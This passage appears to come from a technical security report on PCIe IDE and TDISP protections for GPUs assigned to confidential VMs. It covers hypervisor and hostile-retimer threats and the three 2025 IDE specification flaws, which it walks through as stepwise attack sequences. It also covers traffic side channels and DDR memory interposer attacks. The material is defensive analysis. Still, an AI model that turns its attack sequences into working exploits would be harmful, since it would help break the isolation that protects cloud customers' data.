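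2. Does the TSM have a secure session with the GPU's DSM, and is it with the same GPU that the VM has been shown?
3. Did the TSM install all the keys for the IDE stream?
4. Did the hypervisor configure the function and map its addresses as expected?

The VM receives the GPU's certificates and measurements from the hypervisor and checks them against its own policy. A malicious hypervisor might present the certificate of a GPU that meets the policy while assigning the VM a different GPU. To detect this, the TSM keeps a digest of the information it obtained from the GPU when it opened the session. The VM computes a digest of what the hypervisor delivered and has the TSM compare the two. The TSM can also confirm that it installed the keys.

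To answer the fourth question, the VM needs the interface report, which the GPU sends through the encrypted session. The report lists the function's address ranges in order, marks any that the GPU does not protect, and gives settings such as whether the GPU caches address translations. One entry shows whether the GPU allows firmware updates while the function is locked or running. Intel's TSM ignores this entry, so the VM has to check it. If updates are allowed, the GPU may later handle the VM's data with firmware that the VM has not approved. The VM can refuse such a function or request new measurements after an update.

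If the report is satisfactory, the VM accepts the address ranges. The TSM compares each pending mapping with the report and activates it only if they match. The VM also accepts the mappings that let the GPU access the VM's memory. Finally, the VM asks the TSM to send a start request, and the function enters the RUN state.

The hypervisor cannot send the start request on its own, because the TSM lets it lock an interface, stop it or query its state, but not start it. The start request must also contain a random number that the GPU issued when it locked the function. If the hypervisor unlocked the function after the inspection, changed it and locked it again, the number would be out of date. *Verification of PCIe's TDISP for Device Interface Security* (Makhija, 2025) lists a mismatch in this number among the errors that the GPU must report.

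AMD's sequence, outlined in *TDISP enablement*, differs slightly. One host command takes the function through both LOCKED and RUN, and the VM inspects the function afterwards. The function's memory and its access to the VM stay blocked until the VM approves, so no private data moves before then.

### How the T bit separates the VM from the hypervisor

In the RUN state, the GPU uses the T bit in the IDE prefix to distinguish the VM's packets from the hypervisor's, since both arrive encrypted on the same stream. The processor sets this bit only when a confidential VM accesses an address that the TSM has mapped for it, and software has no other way to set it. Because the MAC covers the prefix, a retimer cannot change the bit undetected.

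The GPU accepts a packet for protected memory only if the function is in RUN, the T bit is 1 and the packet belongs to the recorded stream. The VM's write of 4,096 meets all three conditions. The hypervisor's write of 8,192 has a valid MAC, but its T bit is 0, so the GPU rejects it.

The GPU also sets the T bit in its requests when it reads the VM's memory. The root port checks the MAC and confirms that the sender's ID is within the range configured for that stream. The IOMMU then translates the address with tables that only the TSM can change. A request without the T bit goes through the hypervisor's ordinary tables and cannot reach private memory. A hostile retimer cannot reach private memory by forging requests in the GPU's name, because it cannot produce a valid MAC for a packet with the T bit set.

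The T bit shows only where a packet came from, not whether its destination is private. The GPU cannot determine whether an address in the server's memory is private to the VM or shared with the hypervisor, so the VM itself has to keep secrets out of shared memory. The VM must also avoid any GPU range that the report marks as unprotected, because the GPU accepts packets there in any state and with either value of the bit.

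### Events that force ERROR

TDISP does not require encryption for the packets that read and write configuration registers, and Intel's hosts send them outside the Selective stream. A hostile retimer could forge one of these packets, and the hypervisor can send one at any time. The DSM therefore monitors the locked registers. If anyone changes a setting that affects the function's security, the GPU moves the function to the ERROR state.

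Several other events have the same effect:

- someone resets the function while it is locked or running;
- the function's identity on the bus changes;
- the IDE stream becomes insecure or the SPDM session ends;
- the GPU receives a packet marked as containing corrupted data;
- a read by the GPU fails or remains unanswered after retries.

According to Manocha, a reset of the physical function puts every locked or running virtual function into ERROR.

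A malicious retimer can cause some of these events, for example by flipping one bit to bring down the IDE stream. All the TDIs on one device use the same stream to the processor, so flipping that bit could stop the work of every confidential VM that shares the GPU.

TDISP requires the GPU to stop immediately but not to alert the VM, since an attacker could block any alert. The VM usually notices when a register read returns all ones, and it can then query the function's state through the TSM. To recover, the hypervisor stops the interface and the GPU erases the VM's data before returning to CONFIG_UNLOCKED. If the stream also failed, the host must set it up again. The VM must repeat its checks before the function can return to RUN.

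### Attacks by the hypervisor and attacks on the wire

The clearest example of what TDISP adds to IDE is protection against remapped addresses. Suppose the GPU function has two pages of registers, one for commands and one for status. A hostile hypervisor could swap them, so that the VM's commands go to the status page. It could also map the VM's address to a page of another device, or to ordinary memory, and wait for the VM to write a secret there. IDE would not detect these changes, because each packet would leave the processor with the address that the hypervisor's mapping produced. Comparing the mappings with the GPU's own report reveals them.

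The hypervisor might instead change the mappings that the GPU uses, so that the same address maps to one page for the VM and another for the GPU. Intel prevents this by having the processor and the IOMMU use the same protected table for the VM's memory. The TSM also clears old translations from the processor and IOMMU caches whenever a mapping changes.

| Attack | Attacker | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
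| Reading or changing data in a packet | Retimer or switch | Selective IDE stream |
| Forging a request from the GPU | Retimer or another device | IDE key and check of the sender's identity |
| Writing to the VM's protected GPU memory | Hypervisor or another VM | T bit |
| Changing the function's settings after the VM's inspection | Hypervisor, or retimer by forging a configuration packet | Lock and ERROR state |
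| Swapping or redirecting the VM's addresses | Hypervisor | Interface report and TSM's mapping check |
| Showing the VM another GPU's certificate | Hypervisor | Digest held by the TSM |

IDE, SPDM and a firm policy against unencrypted operation could therefore be enough for a company that trusts its own host software but worries about retimers and interposers. A customer renting a confidential VM also needs TDISP, because someone else controls the hypervisor.

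### Who must still be trusted

Intel's design leaves the hypervisor and the switches outside the trusted group. A retimer, which holds no keys, is outside it as well. The VM still has to trust these parties:

| Trusted party | What the VM relies on it to do |
|---|---|
| Processor | Isolate VMs, protect the keys in the root port and set the T bit correctly |
| TSM | Open sessions with the right device, install keys and check mappings |
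| GPU hardware | Keep its private key and IDE keys secret, and separate the functions of different VMs |
| DSM firmware | Report measurements truthfully, enforce the lock and enter ERROR when required |
| Certificate issuers | Certify only genuine devices and protect their signing keys |

The manufacturer usually also publishes the reference measurements, so if it approves flawed firmware, the VM's check will still pass. The VM's owner also has to trust the GPU driver inside the VM, because the driver handles the data before encryption and after decryption.

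The trusted part of the host can be larger than it appears. The TDX module cannot be interrupted, so Intel moved SPDM's slow public-key calculations into a separate confidential VM called the provisioning agent. The module checks the agent's digest before accepting session keys from it. Every confidential VM that uses TDX Connect depends on this agent, but the evidence a VM receives about its own trusted software does not list the agent separately.

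A VM that accepts one virtual function must trust the DSM of the entire GPU. When two VMs share a GPU, both rely on it not to use one VM's identity when it accesses memory for the other. A flaw in the DSM could expose both VMs, even if all the keys and certificates were valid.

Trust in certificate issuers matters most directly for retimers, because an attacker who obtained an issuer's signing key could certify their own key and put it into a substituted retimer. The result would be the same as with a key extracted from a genuine GPU. A list of approved individual GPUs would still block this attack if the VM checked each device's public key and not just the issuer's signature.

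## Flaws found in the IDE specification

On 9 December 2025, PCI-SIG and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US clearing house for vulnerability reports, disclosed three gaps that Intel employees had found in the specifications for IDE and TDISP. Because the gaps are in the specifications, a chip can follow every rule, have a genuine certificate and keep its keys secret, and still be vulnerable. According to The Hacker News, PCI-SIG says the problems date back to PCIe 5.0, the first version with IDE.

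All three attacks work by delaying or reordering packets, which a device in the middle of the link can do without a key. The device needs a data link layer to hold back one packet while forwarding others, so the most likely attacking devices are a substituted retimer, an added interposer or a compromised switch.

IDE's cryptography works as intended in these attacks. A valid MAC shows that a key holder made the packet, that nobody changed it, and that it is next in its sub-stream. The receiver cannot tell from the MAC how long the packet was in transit, or whether a packet from another sub-stream should have arrived first. An attacker can therefore delay genuine packets or reorder them across sub-streams, and the receiver decrypts them without an error.

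### A read that overtakes a write

CVE-2025-9612, which Intel calls Forbidden IDE Reordering, concerns the order of reads and writes. PCIe lets a write pass a waiting read because traffic could otherwise deadlock (Design & Reuse, *Unraveling the PCIe ECN Unordered IO (UIO) Feature*, 2024), but a read must not pass a write. One reason is that a read must not complete before an earlier write to the same address (Intel, *Arria V Avalon-ST Interface for PCIe Solutions User Guide*).

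Drivers rely on this rule to confirm that a write has arrived. Because a write gets no reply, the driver follows it with a read from the same device. The read cannot overtake the write, so a reply to the read means the write has already arrived.

IDE uses separate keys and counters for reads and writes, so the receiver cannot tell from their nonces which should come first. The count of posted requests in the IDE prefix is supposed to enforce the order. However, according to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, a limitation in this enforcement lets reads bypass writes "in certain circumstances", which Intel's summary does not specify. The CERT/CC note attributes the flaw to a missing integrity check at the receiving port.

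In those circumstances, an attack could run like this:

1. A driver in a confidential VM writes a command that tells the GPU to stop using a block of memory.
2. The driver reads a GPU register to make sure that the command has arrived.
3. The hostile retimer holds back the write and forwards the read.
4. The GPU answers the read, and the driver starts to use the memory for something else.
5. The GPU, which has not yet received the command, overwrites the new data.

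The retimer then releases the write, which still has the nonce that the GPU expects. The attacker has corrupted the VM's data without reading it, and could choose when to do so but not which values were written.

AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) includes replay as well as reordering in its description of the flaw, while Intel's summary mentions only reordering. AMD does not explain how a replayed packet would pass the counter check.

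### A late reply that answers the wrong request

CVE-2025-9613 (Completion Timeout Redirection) concerns the tags that match replies to requests. Two open requests from the same sender must not share a tag. If no reply arrives within a set time, the request times out and the sender may reuse the tag.

The rules did not give enough guidance on how to handle a late reply. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in PCI Express (PCIe) Base Specification documentation* (2025), the receiver matches the late reply to a newer request with the same tag and accepts the wrong data.

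For example, two confidential VMs, A and B, may use different functions of one GPU:

1. The processor reads a value from the GPU for VM A, using tag 7.
2. The GPU sends an encrypted reply, which the retimer holds back.
3. The read times out, and the processor releases tag 7.
4. The processor uses tag 7 for a read by VM B.
5. The retimer releases the old reply, and VM B receives VM A's data.

The old reply passes the MAC check because the GPU made it with the right key and it is the next reply in its sub-stream. The attacker can tell when to release it because the tag is in the part of the header that IDE leaves readable. If the attacker also rents VM B, this could expose VM A's data. Otherwise, VM B computes with a wrong value.

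The CERT/CC note describes an attacker who "injects a packet with a matching tag". With IDE on, that packet must be a genuine one the attacker delayed, since a forged reply would fail the MAC check.

An operator who investigates timeouts on protected streams would have a chance of noticing the attack. All replies in one direction share a counter, so the retimer must also hold back every later reply on the stream, and other reads may time out too.

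Altered firmware on a stock retimer might allow a crude version of this attack by interrupting the whole link until a read times out. The GPU's port would still have a copy of the reply and would resend it when the link recovered. This is speculative, and such a long interruption might well bring the link down completely and end the attack.

### An old write that reaches a new customer

CVE-2025-9614, or Delayed Posted Redirection, arises when a GPU function passes from one VM to another. The sender cannot detect whether an earlier write is still in transit, and the GPU's shared IDE stream can stay open during the transfer. The specification gave too little guidance on clearing old packets from the stream, or changing its keys, before the next VM starts using the function.

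The worst case is a malicious customer who works with whoever controls the retimer:

1. The customer's VM writes a command to a GPU function, and the retimer holds it back.
2. The hypervisor takes the function away from that VM and assigns it to a victim's VM.
3. The victim's VM inspects the function, accepts it and starts it.
4. The retimer releases the old command.

The function is in the RUN state again, and the old command has the T bit set and belongs to the right stream, so the GPU treats the command as the victim's. Unlike in the reordering attack, the attacker has chosen the content. When the GPU locks a function, it finishes or discards earlier transfers, but it cannot do that with a write it has not received.

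The retimer also has to hold back every later protected write in the same direction, or the nonces will not match. The reassignment can still happen, because Intel's hosts send configuration requests outside the Selective stream, and the TDISP messages travel by the same route.

The attack could also work in the other direction. If the retimer delays a result that the GPU is writing to the first VM's memory, the IOMMU may translate the address with the second VM's tables. The result would then be written to the second VM's memory, where it could expose the first customer's data or corrupt the second's.

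The host could flush old writes by sending a read behind them and waiting for the reply. This works only if reads cannot overtake writes, so an attacker exploiting CVE-2025-9612 could make the flush appear complete while a write was still in transit.

New keys are a stronger defence, provided the receiver has stopped accepting the old ones. In an ordinary key change, the receiver switches only when the first packet with the new key arrives, and the retimer could hold back that packet too. The host and the GPU therefore have to invalidate the old key, or confirm the switch, before the new VM starts. After that, the old write fails the MAC check, so it can still bring down the stream but cannot change the victim's data.

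### Scores from 1.8 to 6.5

Severity ratings for these flaws range from low to medium on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The ratings differ partly because they use two versions of the system. AMD gives only version 4.0 scores, the public databases mostly show version 3.1, and Intel (2025) gives both.

| Flaw | Intel and AMD, version 4.0 | Intel, version 3.1 | Public databases, version 3.1 |
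|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-9612 (read overtakes write) | 1.8 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| CVE-2025-9613 (late reply) | 1.8 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| CVE-2025-9614 (old write) | 1.8 | 3.0 | 6.5 |

The database scores in the first two rows come from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), as MITRE's *CVE-2025-9612* (2025) and GCVE's *CVE-2025-9613* (2025) show. The score in the last row comes from Tenable's *CVE-2025-9614* (2025). As of its last change in January 2026, NVD's *CVE-2025-9612 Detail* (2025) had no version 4.0 score from NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

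Intel and CISA both rate the possible impact as low for confidentiality and integrity, and none for availability. This contributes 2.51 points to the CVSS 3.1 score. The rest of the score depends on how easy the attack is to carry out, which the formula calculates by multiplying 8.22 by factors for the attacker's access, the complexity of the attack, the privileges required and the need for a user's help.

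For CVE-2025-9612, Intel assumes an attacker who already has privileged access to the host software and carries out a highly complex attack. CISA assumes an attacker on the same machine with no privileges and an attack of low complexity:

Intel: 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.44 × 0.27 × 0.85 = 0.46

CISA: 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.52

Adding 2.51 and rounding up gives 3.0 and 5.1. The other two flaws score 6.5 partly because they are rated as exploitable over a network, which raises the access factor from 0.55 to 0.85.

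The assumption that the attack can be made over a network is hard to defend, because an attacker has to delay particular packets inside a server and the descriptions of the flaws give no way to do that remotely. CISA's record for CVE-2025-9613 even classes the attack as automatable. The low complexity rating is also doubtful, because the attack may require a purpose-built chip and exact timing.

However, Intel's assumptions do not describe a hostile retimer either. Someone who substitutes the chip needs physical access but no privileges on the host. With those values and high complexity, the same formula gives 3.1, which is still low:

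8.22 × 0.20 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.52

CVSS gives a lower score to attacks that require privileged access because anyone with that access can usually do great damage anyway. That reasoning does not suit confidential VMs, which are meant to protect data from a privileged host. An attack by the hypervisor is the main concern for customers who rent these VMs, and a score of 1.8 or 3.0 understates it. PCI-SIG itself warns, in a passage quoted by The Hacker News, that an adversary could breach the isolation between trusted execution environments.

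### Which products have the flaws

Of the 25 organisations that CERT/CC lists, only Intel and AMD had confirmed by the day of disclosure that the flaws affect their products. Intel lists as affected its Xeon 6 processors with P-cores (its faster type of core) and the related Xeon 6700P-B and 6500P-B chips for network equipment. AMD wrote that the flaws may affect its EPYC 9005 and EPYC Embedded 9005 processors, and that it was waiting for more details from PCI-SIG.

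NVIDIA, Dell, F5 and Keysight were listed as not affected. The status of the other 19 was unknown. These included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which all rent out AI servers, and Synopsys, which sells IDE engines to chip designers.

NVIDIA gave no reason for answering "not affected", so its entry does not show whether its GPUs already handled these cases correctly or did not use the relevant features. Dell gave the same answer, but it sells servers with Intel and AMD processors, so its answer presumably covers only its own components. A buyer of a Dell server with a Xeon 6 processor should still follow Intel's advice.

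The list includes no retimer makers, which fits how IDE works, since a stock retimer has no IDE layer to fix. Updating the retimer's firmware would not remove any of the three flaws.

The public record hardly changed over the following months. AMD's bulletin was still at its first revision in June 2026, without the promised details. CERT/CC's data record was still at the revision from the day of disclosure in September 2026, so the 19 unknown entries remained. These companies may have informed customers privately or corrected later products without updating the list.

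### The correction in the standard

PCI-SIG issued a draft change called "IDE TLP Reordering Enhancement" to correct the order of reads and writes. Intel calls the new mechanism IDE Escort, but its summary does not explain how it works. PCI-SIG wrote the change for PCIe 7.0, which it had released only in June 2025 (Converge Digest, *PCI-SIG Finalizes PCIe 7.0 Specification at 128.0 GT/s*, 2025). Revisions 6.5 and 7.1 are to include it, and MITRE's record lists all earlier versions as affected.

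Makers of PCIe 5.0 products may also adopt the change in their designs, but this does not mean that a chip already in a server can receive it.

Intel describes the other two flaws as gaps in TDISP, and PCI-SIG deals with them through new implementation guidance. CERT/CC expects updates to both firmware and hardware, but neither Intel nor AMD specifies in its advisory which corrections need new silicon. The way ports divide their work suggests the following:

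| Flaw | Correction | Is firmware likely to be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Read overtakes write | IDE Escort | Probably not, unless the port's circuits are configurable |
| Late reply | Guidance on timeouts and tags | Perhaps, if firmware can block the tag or close the stream after a timeout |
| Old write | Guidance on flushing and new keys | Probably, because firmware usually controls reassignment and keys |

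A port has to check packet order at the full speed of the link, which firmware is far too slow to do. Each port also checks only what it receives, so full protection needs the correction at both ends. A corrected GPU would detect a reordered read from the processor, but an older processor might still accept a reordered read from the GPU.

Reassigning a GPU function is much rarer, and the TSM and DSM already manage it. For CVE-2025-9614, Intel recommends the first production release of TDX Connect as an additional defence, and expected it to come with version 2.1 of the TDX module. Intel therefore disclosed the flaws before its own TDISP implementation reached production, which limited the number of customers at risk.

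Operators can reduce the risk in the meantime. If one VM has a whole GPU to itself, a late reply cannot reach another customer using the GPU at the same time. Closing the IDE stream between customers and setting it up again with new keys makes an old write useless. Neither measure prevents a read from overtaking a write within one customer's work.

### Exploits and later discoveries

No attack using these flaws is publicly known. In December 2025, CISA recorded no exploitation of any of them, according to MITRE's record and GCVE's pages, including GCVE's *CVE-2025-9614* (2025). Cybersecurity Help's *Improper validation of integrity check value in PCI Express (PCIe) Base Specification* (2025) lists no public exploit for CVE-2025-9612.

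In October 2026, GCVE listed a predicted 0.2 percent chance that someone would exploit CVE-2025-9613 within 30 days. Such forecasts are unreliable for hardware attacks, which may target a single server and leave no network traffic to observe. SecurityWeek's *Intel, AMD Processors Affected by PCIe Vulnerabilities* suggests that the flaws would mainly interest hardware researchers and sophisticated attackers with a specific target.

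The three flaws were still the newest entries in Intel's *Advisory Guidance* in November 2026. Other organisations may have found problems with IDE or TDISP that are not listed there.

Researchers have found serious flaws in the processor features that TDISP depends on. In April 2026, a team at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential VMs. According to Tom's Hardware, a malicious host can misdirect memory traffic inside the processor during start-up, then read and change a VM's memory and forge its attestation reports. The attack uses only software and worked every time.

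Google's researchers described a flaw in Intel's TDX, CVE-2025-30513, that a host could exploit while moving a confidential VM to another machine. SecurityWeek reports that the host could switch the VM into a debugging mode and read its decrypted contents, even after the VM had passed attestation. The flaw does not involve IDE or the PCIe link. A host that can exploit it does not need a hostile retimer, because it can take the data from the VM before the root port encrypts it.

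## What an encrypted link still leaves open

Suppose both ports implement IDE and TDISP correctly, including the corrections for the 2025 flaws, and a Selective stream connects the processor to the GPU. A hostile retimer between them has no key, so it cannot read the protected data or change it undetected. It can still observe traffic patterns, disrupt the link and tamper with packets outside the stream. An attacker can also bypass the link and attack the data in the processor's memory.

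### What an observer learns without a key

Each packet's header shows its type, length, sender and address, though partial header encryption can hide part of the address. The T bit marks packets that belong to a confidential VM. A purpose-built retimer can record all of this, along with the time and direction of every packet.

An observer can find a model's size by adding up the packets' length fields while a server loads it. If the server divides a 140-gigabyte model evenly among eight GPUs, each link would carry 17.5 gigabytes. The observer might recognise a well-known model from its size without learning any of its weights.

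Sending data in fixed-size pieces does little to hide how much is sent. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, a probe counted 17,505 calls of about 517 kilobytes each as software decrypted 8.25 GiB of traffic from a GPU. Anyone who could count the pieces would therefore know the volume almost exactly.

In the same benchmark, the copies that cross PCIe include prompts and the read-back of chosen tokens (the word fragments a model produces). If a server handled one request at a time, a retimer might detect a burst of data for the prompt and then a small transfer for each token. This would reveal roughly how long the answer was and how fast the model produced it. Servers usually process many requests together, which makes it much harder to isolate one user's answer.

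*PAGE404* (2026) provides some evidence that timing alone can reveal whether a language model is reading the prompt or writing the answer. Its attacker measures delays in moving memory pages while a GPU runs Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. In traces from 20 prompts, the delays distinguished the two phases. The attacker already knows which model is running, and the model handles one prompt at a time.

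*The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) argues more generally that if different activities produce different traffic patterns, and the observer records details such as length, timing and direction, the observations must contain some information about the activity. The proof shows only that this information is greater than zero, so how much an attacker can recover has to be measured experimentally.

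### Workloads identified from traffic patterns

In *Invisible Probe*, Tan, Wan and colleagues spied on a GPU through a network card that shared a PCIe switch with it. Their program repeatedly read four bytes of the server's memory through the card and timed each reply. A reply took about 1.3 microseconds on a quiet link and 9.6 microseconds when the GPU was moving a large array. They could take up to 770,000 measurements per second and trained a neural network to match the timing patterns to known activities.

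The attack detected all 480 keystrokes that a volunteer typed over a remote desktop, with five false alarms. In 96.31 percent of cases, it identified which of 100 web pages a user had opened. It also identified which of ten machine learning models a victim was training, with no errors. But Tan and colleagues could not recover a model's individual layers, because they could not tell where one layer ended and the next began.

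Side, Yao and Zhang point out in *LockedDown* that the GPU in most computers has its own lanes to the processor. They attacked this arrangement with a program that shared the victim's GPU. The program kept the link busy by copying its own data, at 12.2 of a possible 15.8 gigabytes per second on one card, and timed how much the victim's traffic slowed the copying. From these delays, they identified web pages with up to 95.2 percent accuracy, or 90.6 percent when the victim used the Tor browser, which is designed to hide browsing activity.

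NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs, leaks in a similar way. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) used contention on the link and the GPU's performance counters, which record how many bytes pass in each direction. They distinguished 18 scientific and deep learning programs with an F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, of up to 97.78 percent. They also identified which of 50 characters Blender, a 3D program, was drawing, with a score of 91.56 percent. On Google's cloud, this second attack still scored over 88 percent when attacker and victim were in separate virtual machines.

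| Experiment | What the attacker measured | What the attacker identified | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Invisible Probe* | Delays at a shared PCIe switch | One of 10 machine learning models | 100% accuracy |
| *Invisible Probe* | Delays at a shared PCIe switch | One of 100 web pages | 96.31% accuracy |
| *LockedDown* | Delays on the GPU's own PCIe link | Web pages | 95.2% accuracy |
| *NVBleed* | NVLink traffic volume | One of 18 programs | 97.78% F1 score |
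| *NVBleed*, across virtual machines | NVLink traffic volume | One of 50 Blender characters | Over 88% F1 score |

### How far these results apply to a retimer

These attackers all ran ordinary programs and inferred the victim's traffic from delays or byte counts, without tapping a wire or decrypting anything. Both remain available when the link is encrypted. A retimer on the victim's link is better placed because it can measure each packet directly, without creating congestion that the victim might notice. *NVBleed* is especially relevant because its main evidence was the number of bytes in each direction, which IDE does not hide.

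However, the attackers chose from short lists of activities they had recorded beforehand, so a 100 percent score on ten models does not show that an observer could identify an unfamiliar model or reconstruct its design. The hardware was also old. *Invisible Probe* used a GTX 1080 Ti, and *NVBleed* used P100 and V100 GPUs. Traffic that GPUs exchange over NVLink would not pass through a PCIe retimer. Hu and colleagues did reconstruct architectures without reading data, but half of their evidence came from the GPU's memory bus.

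Researchers still need to run separate experiments on large language models. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, notes that leaks from attention patterns, stored context and speculative decoding (guessing several tokens ahead) have not been studied systematically in trusted execution environments. It is reasonable to assume that a retimer can learn when a model is busy, how much data it exchanges and perhaps which known model it is. None of the experiments discussed here comes close to recovering the text of a prompt from an IDE link.

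Traffic patterns are also easier to smuggle out than contents. A retimer that recorded a four-byte count for each direction every millisecond would produce 64 kilobits per second. This would fit over a one-megabit-per-second management connection, which is far too slow for copying a large model. Altered firmware could record these counts only if the stock chip has a suitable traffic counter, but a substituted chip could include one.

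Some of the proposed defences would not work against a retimer. Zhang and colleagues suggest restricting access to performance counters and giving programs less precise clocks, but a retimer has its own clock and can do its own counting. Padding messages to a standard size and sending dummy messages at regular intervals would be more effective. Padding 50 token transfers per second to four kilobytes each would take only 0.2 megabytes per second. Hiding the loading of a large model would take far more bandwidth, because the dummy traffic would have to be similar in volume to the real traffic.

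### Slowing or stopping the link

Encryption cannot make a retimer forward packets. The simplest attack is to stop forwarding them, which makes the GPU disappear from the server. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) excludes availability from the threat model for NVIDIA's confidential computing.

A less obvious attack is to corrupt some bits without updating the LCRC to match, so that the errors look like noise. The receiving port then requests the packets again. If the signal becomes bad enough, the ports leave normal operation and enter a state called Recovery to retrain the link. Intel's *F-Tile Avalon Streaming IP for PCI Express User Guide* lists signal integrity problems as one cause of this transition. Retries and brief retraining do not disturb IDE.

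After repeated errors, the ports may settle on a lower speed. A retimer could also silence some lanes during training, so that the ports agree on a narrower link. The loss can be large:

| Link | Rate each way | Time to send 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| x16 at 32 GT/s (normal PCIe 5.0) | 63 GB/s | 2.2 seconds |
| x16 at 16 GT/s, or x8 at 32 GT/s | 31.5 GB/s | 4.4 seconds |
| x16 at 2.5 GT/s | 4 GB/s | 35 seconds |
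| x1 at 2.5 GT/s | 0.25 GB/s | Over 9 minutes |

The slower link stays encrypted, and the effect on users depends on the workload. A model whose weights are already in GPU memory needs little PCIe bandwidth to answer prompts. A job that constantly fetches data from the processor's memory would slow down much more. Operators can detect the change by comparing each link's current speed and width with the expected values, but a faulty connector can cause the same change.

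A hostile retimer can also force the stream into its insecure state by altering one protected bit and correcting the LCRC. For CXL memory traffic, Makaram and Harriman say the receiver drops all further IDE traffic until someone resets the link, and the reset clears the keys and any secrets in the device. Under TDISP, the VM must then repeat the whole setup, and the attacker can end the stream again as soon as it finishes.

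Operators can monitor the state of a stream through a status register, but they need correct tools to do so. Kardashevskiy (2024), in *ls-ecaps*, corrected a Linux utility that treated the value 1 as "secure", whereas the PCIe 6.0 specification uses 2. Before the correction, the utility could misreport a stream that was working properly.

Repeated failures could tempt an operator to turn encryption off to restore service, which would give the attacker the same result as forcing the link to run unencrypted at setup. In *Questions from the "Compute Express Link (CXL) Link-level Integrity and Data Encryption" Webinar*, Makaram and Harriman write that a device that needs IDE must confirm that IDE is running before entering a secure mode, and must leave that mode if IDE fails. The safe response to a failing link is therefore to pause sensitive work and repair or replace the hardware.

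### Traffic outside the stream

IDE does not protect the control messages of the physical and data link layers. Forged training sequences and clock-compensation symbols can slow or break the link, but they carry no program data.

The data link layer also sends flow-control messages that report how much buffer space the receiver has free, and the sender waits when there is none. A purpose-built retimer could understate the space to hold up traffic, or overstate it so that the buffer overflows and packets are lost. It could also forge an acknowledgement, so that the sender deletes its copy of a packet that never arrived. IDE would detect that loss at the next packet in the sub-stream. Forging these messages lets an attacker delay or stop protected traffic but not read or alter it.

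Packets that the configuration leaves out of every stream are a more serious gap, because IDE does not stop an attacker from reading, altering and replaying them. MITRE's *TID-114*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, cites a working hardware man-in-the-middle for PCIe that analyses traffic in real time and can locate, copy and replay data. If a Selective stream protects a GPU's traffic, an attacker with such a device would have to look for packets left outside the stream, for example because someone set an address range too small.

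Some traffic is deliberately left unprotected, such as configuration requests on Intel's hosts. A retimer can read and forge these requests, although a forged change to a locked security setting would move the GPU function to the ERROR state.

Gu and colleagues scanned the 16-megabyte address range for the H100 GPU's control registers, reading four bytes at a time. With confidential computing on, 99.78 percent of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned other values. NVIDIA does not document most of these registers, so outsiders cannot judge what they reveal. If software reads them outside an IDE stream, a retimer can read and change the replies.

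The same team found that encrypting only the contents of messages can still let an attacker interfere with how they are processed. The H100 GPU and its driver exchange commands through a buffer in shared memory. The software encrypts the commands but leaves most of the surrounding information unencrypted, including the pointers that mark which command comes next. Someone who changes those pointers could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands.

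Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the host. But the GPU reads the shared buffer over PCIe, so a retimer with circuits that edit packets might carry out the same attack on a link without IDE. An IDE stream that covers the shared buffer would stop the retimer but not the host, which can change the pointers in memory.

Drives, network cards and other devices in a server may not support IDE. Confidential VMs usually protect the data sent to and from these devices in software, with disk encryption and with TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. A retimer on those links could again read the sizes and timing of transfers, but it could read the contents only if the software sent them in plaintext.

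Finally, IDE does not cover the management bus that connects the BMC to the retimer and other chips. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can use the BMC to change GPU settings and can try to install altered GPU firmware, which the GPU's signature checks are meant to stop from running. A stock retimer normally just responds to the BMC, but a substituted chip might be able to initiate messages and try to reconfigure other components on the bus. Whether this worked would depend on which commands those components accept without authentication.

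### Attacks on the processor's memory

When the GPU returns a result, the processor's root port decrypts it, and the processor sends it to main memory over the memory bus, which is another exposed connection. Confidential VMs encrypt their memory with separate keys, independently of IDE. Researchers have recently broken several of these memory protections with interposers placed between the processor and a memory module.

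The Hacker News (2025) describes one such attack, Battering RAM, which used a $50 interposer on DDR4 memory. The device behaved normally during start-up and later redirected protected addresses to attacker-controlled locations. A second attack, TEE.fail, extended this work to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the attack passively collects encrypted memory contents and builds a dictionary that matches them to likely plaintexts. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers could extract attestation keys this way and use them to compromise NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing.

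*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) disclosed an interposer that tampers with DDR5 memory. It is a small board of analogue switches that runs at the memory's full speed, and its parts cost $159. The interposer causes the memory module to reject selected writes and hides the error from the processor. The old contents remain in memory and still decrypt correctly, so the processor treats them as current.

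The attack works because memory encryption in Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP does not guarantee freshness, which means that data is the latest version. IDE uses counters to guarantee freshness for packets. A link needs only a few counters, but a server with one terabyte of memory has about 16 billion 64-byte blocks, each of which can change separately.

On Intel TDX, the attack targets the tables that determine which memory a confidential VM can reach. The TDX module clears each new table before use. *DDRop* discards the clearing writes, so the table keeps entries that the attacker prepared. A VM under the attacker's control can then reach any address in the server's memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues demonstrated two consequences:

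- **Reading another VM.** The attacker corrupts the victim's settings, with a 50 percent chance on each attempt of switching on debug mode. The hypervisor can then read the victim's memory in plaintext and restore the settings afterwards. The victim keeps running, and its attestation does not change.
- **Forging attestation.** The attacker starts a VM with a backdoor and replaces its recorded launch measurement with that of a trusted one. The TDX module then signs a valid report containing the false measurement.

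Intel offers a stronger memory mode with cryptographic integrity checks. This mode blocks the first attack but not the second, because the attacker's VM uses its own key. *DDRop* can also interfere with confidential VMs on AMD processors, but the forged attestation applies only to Intel.

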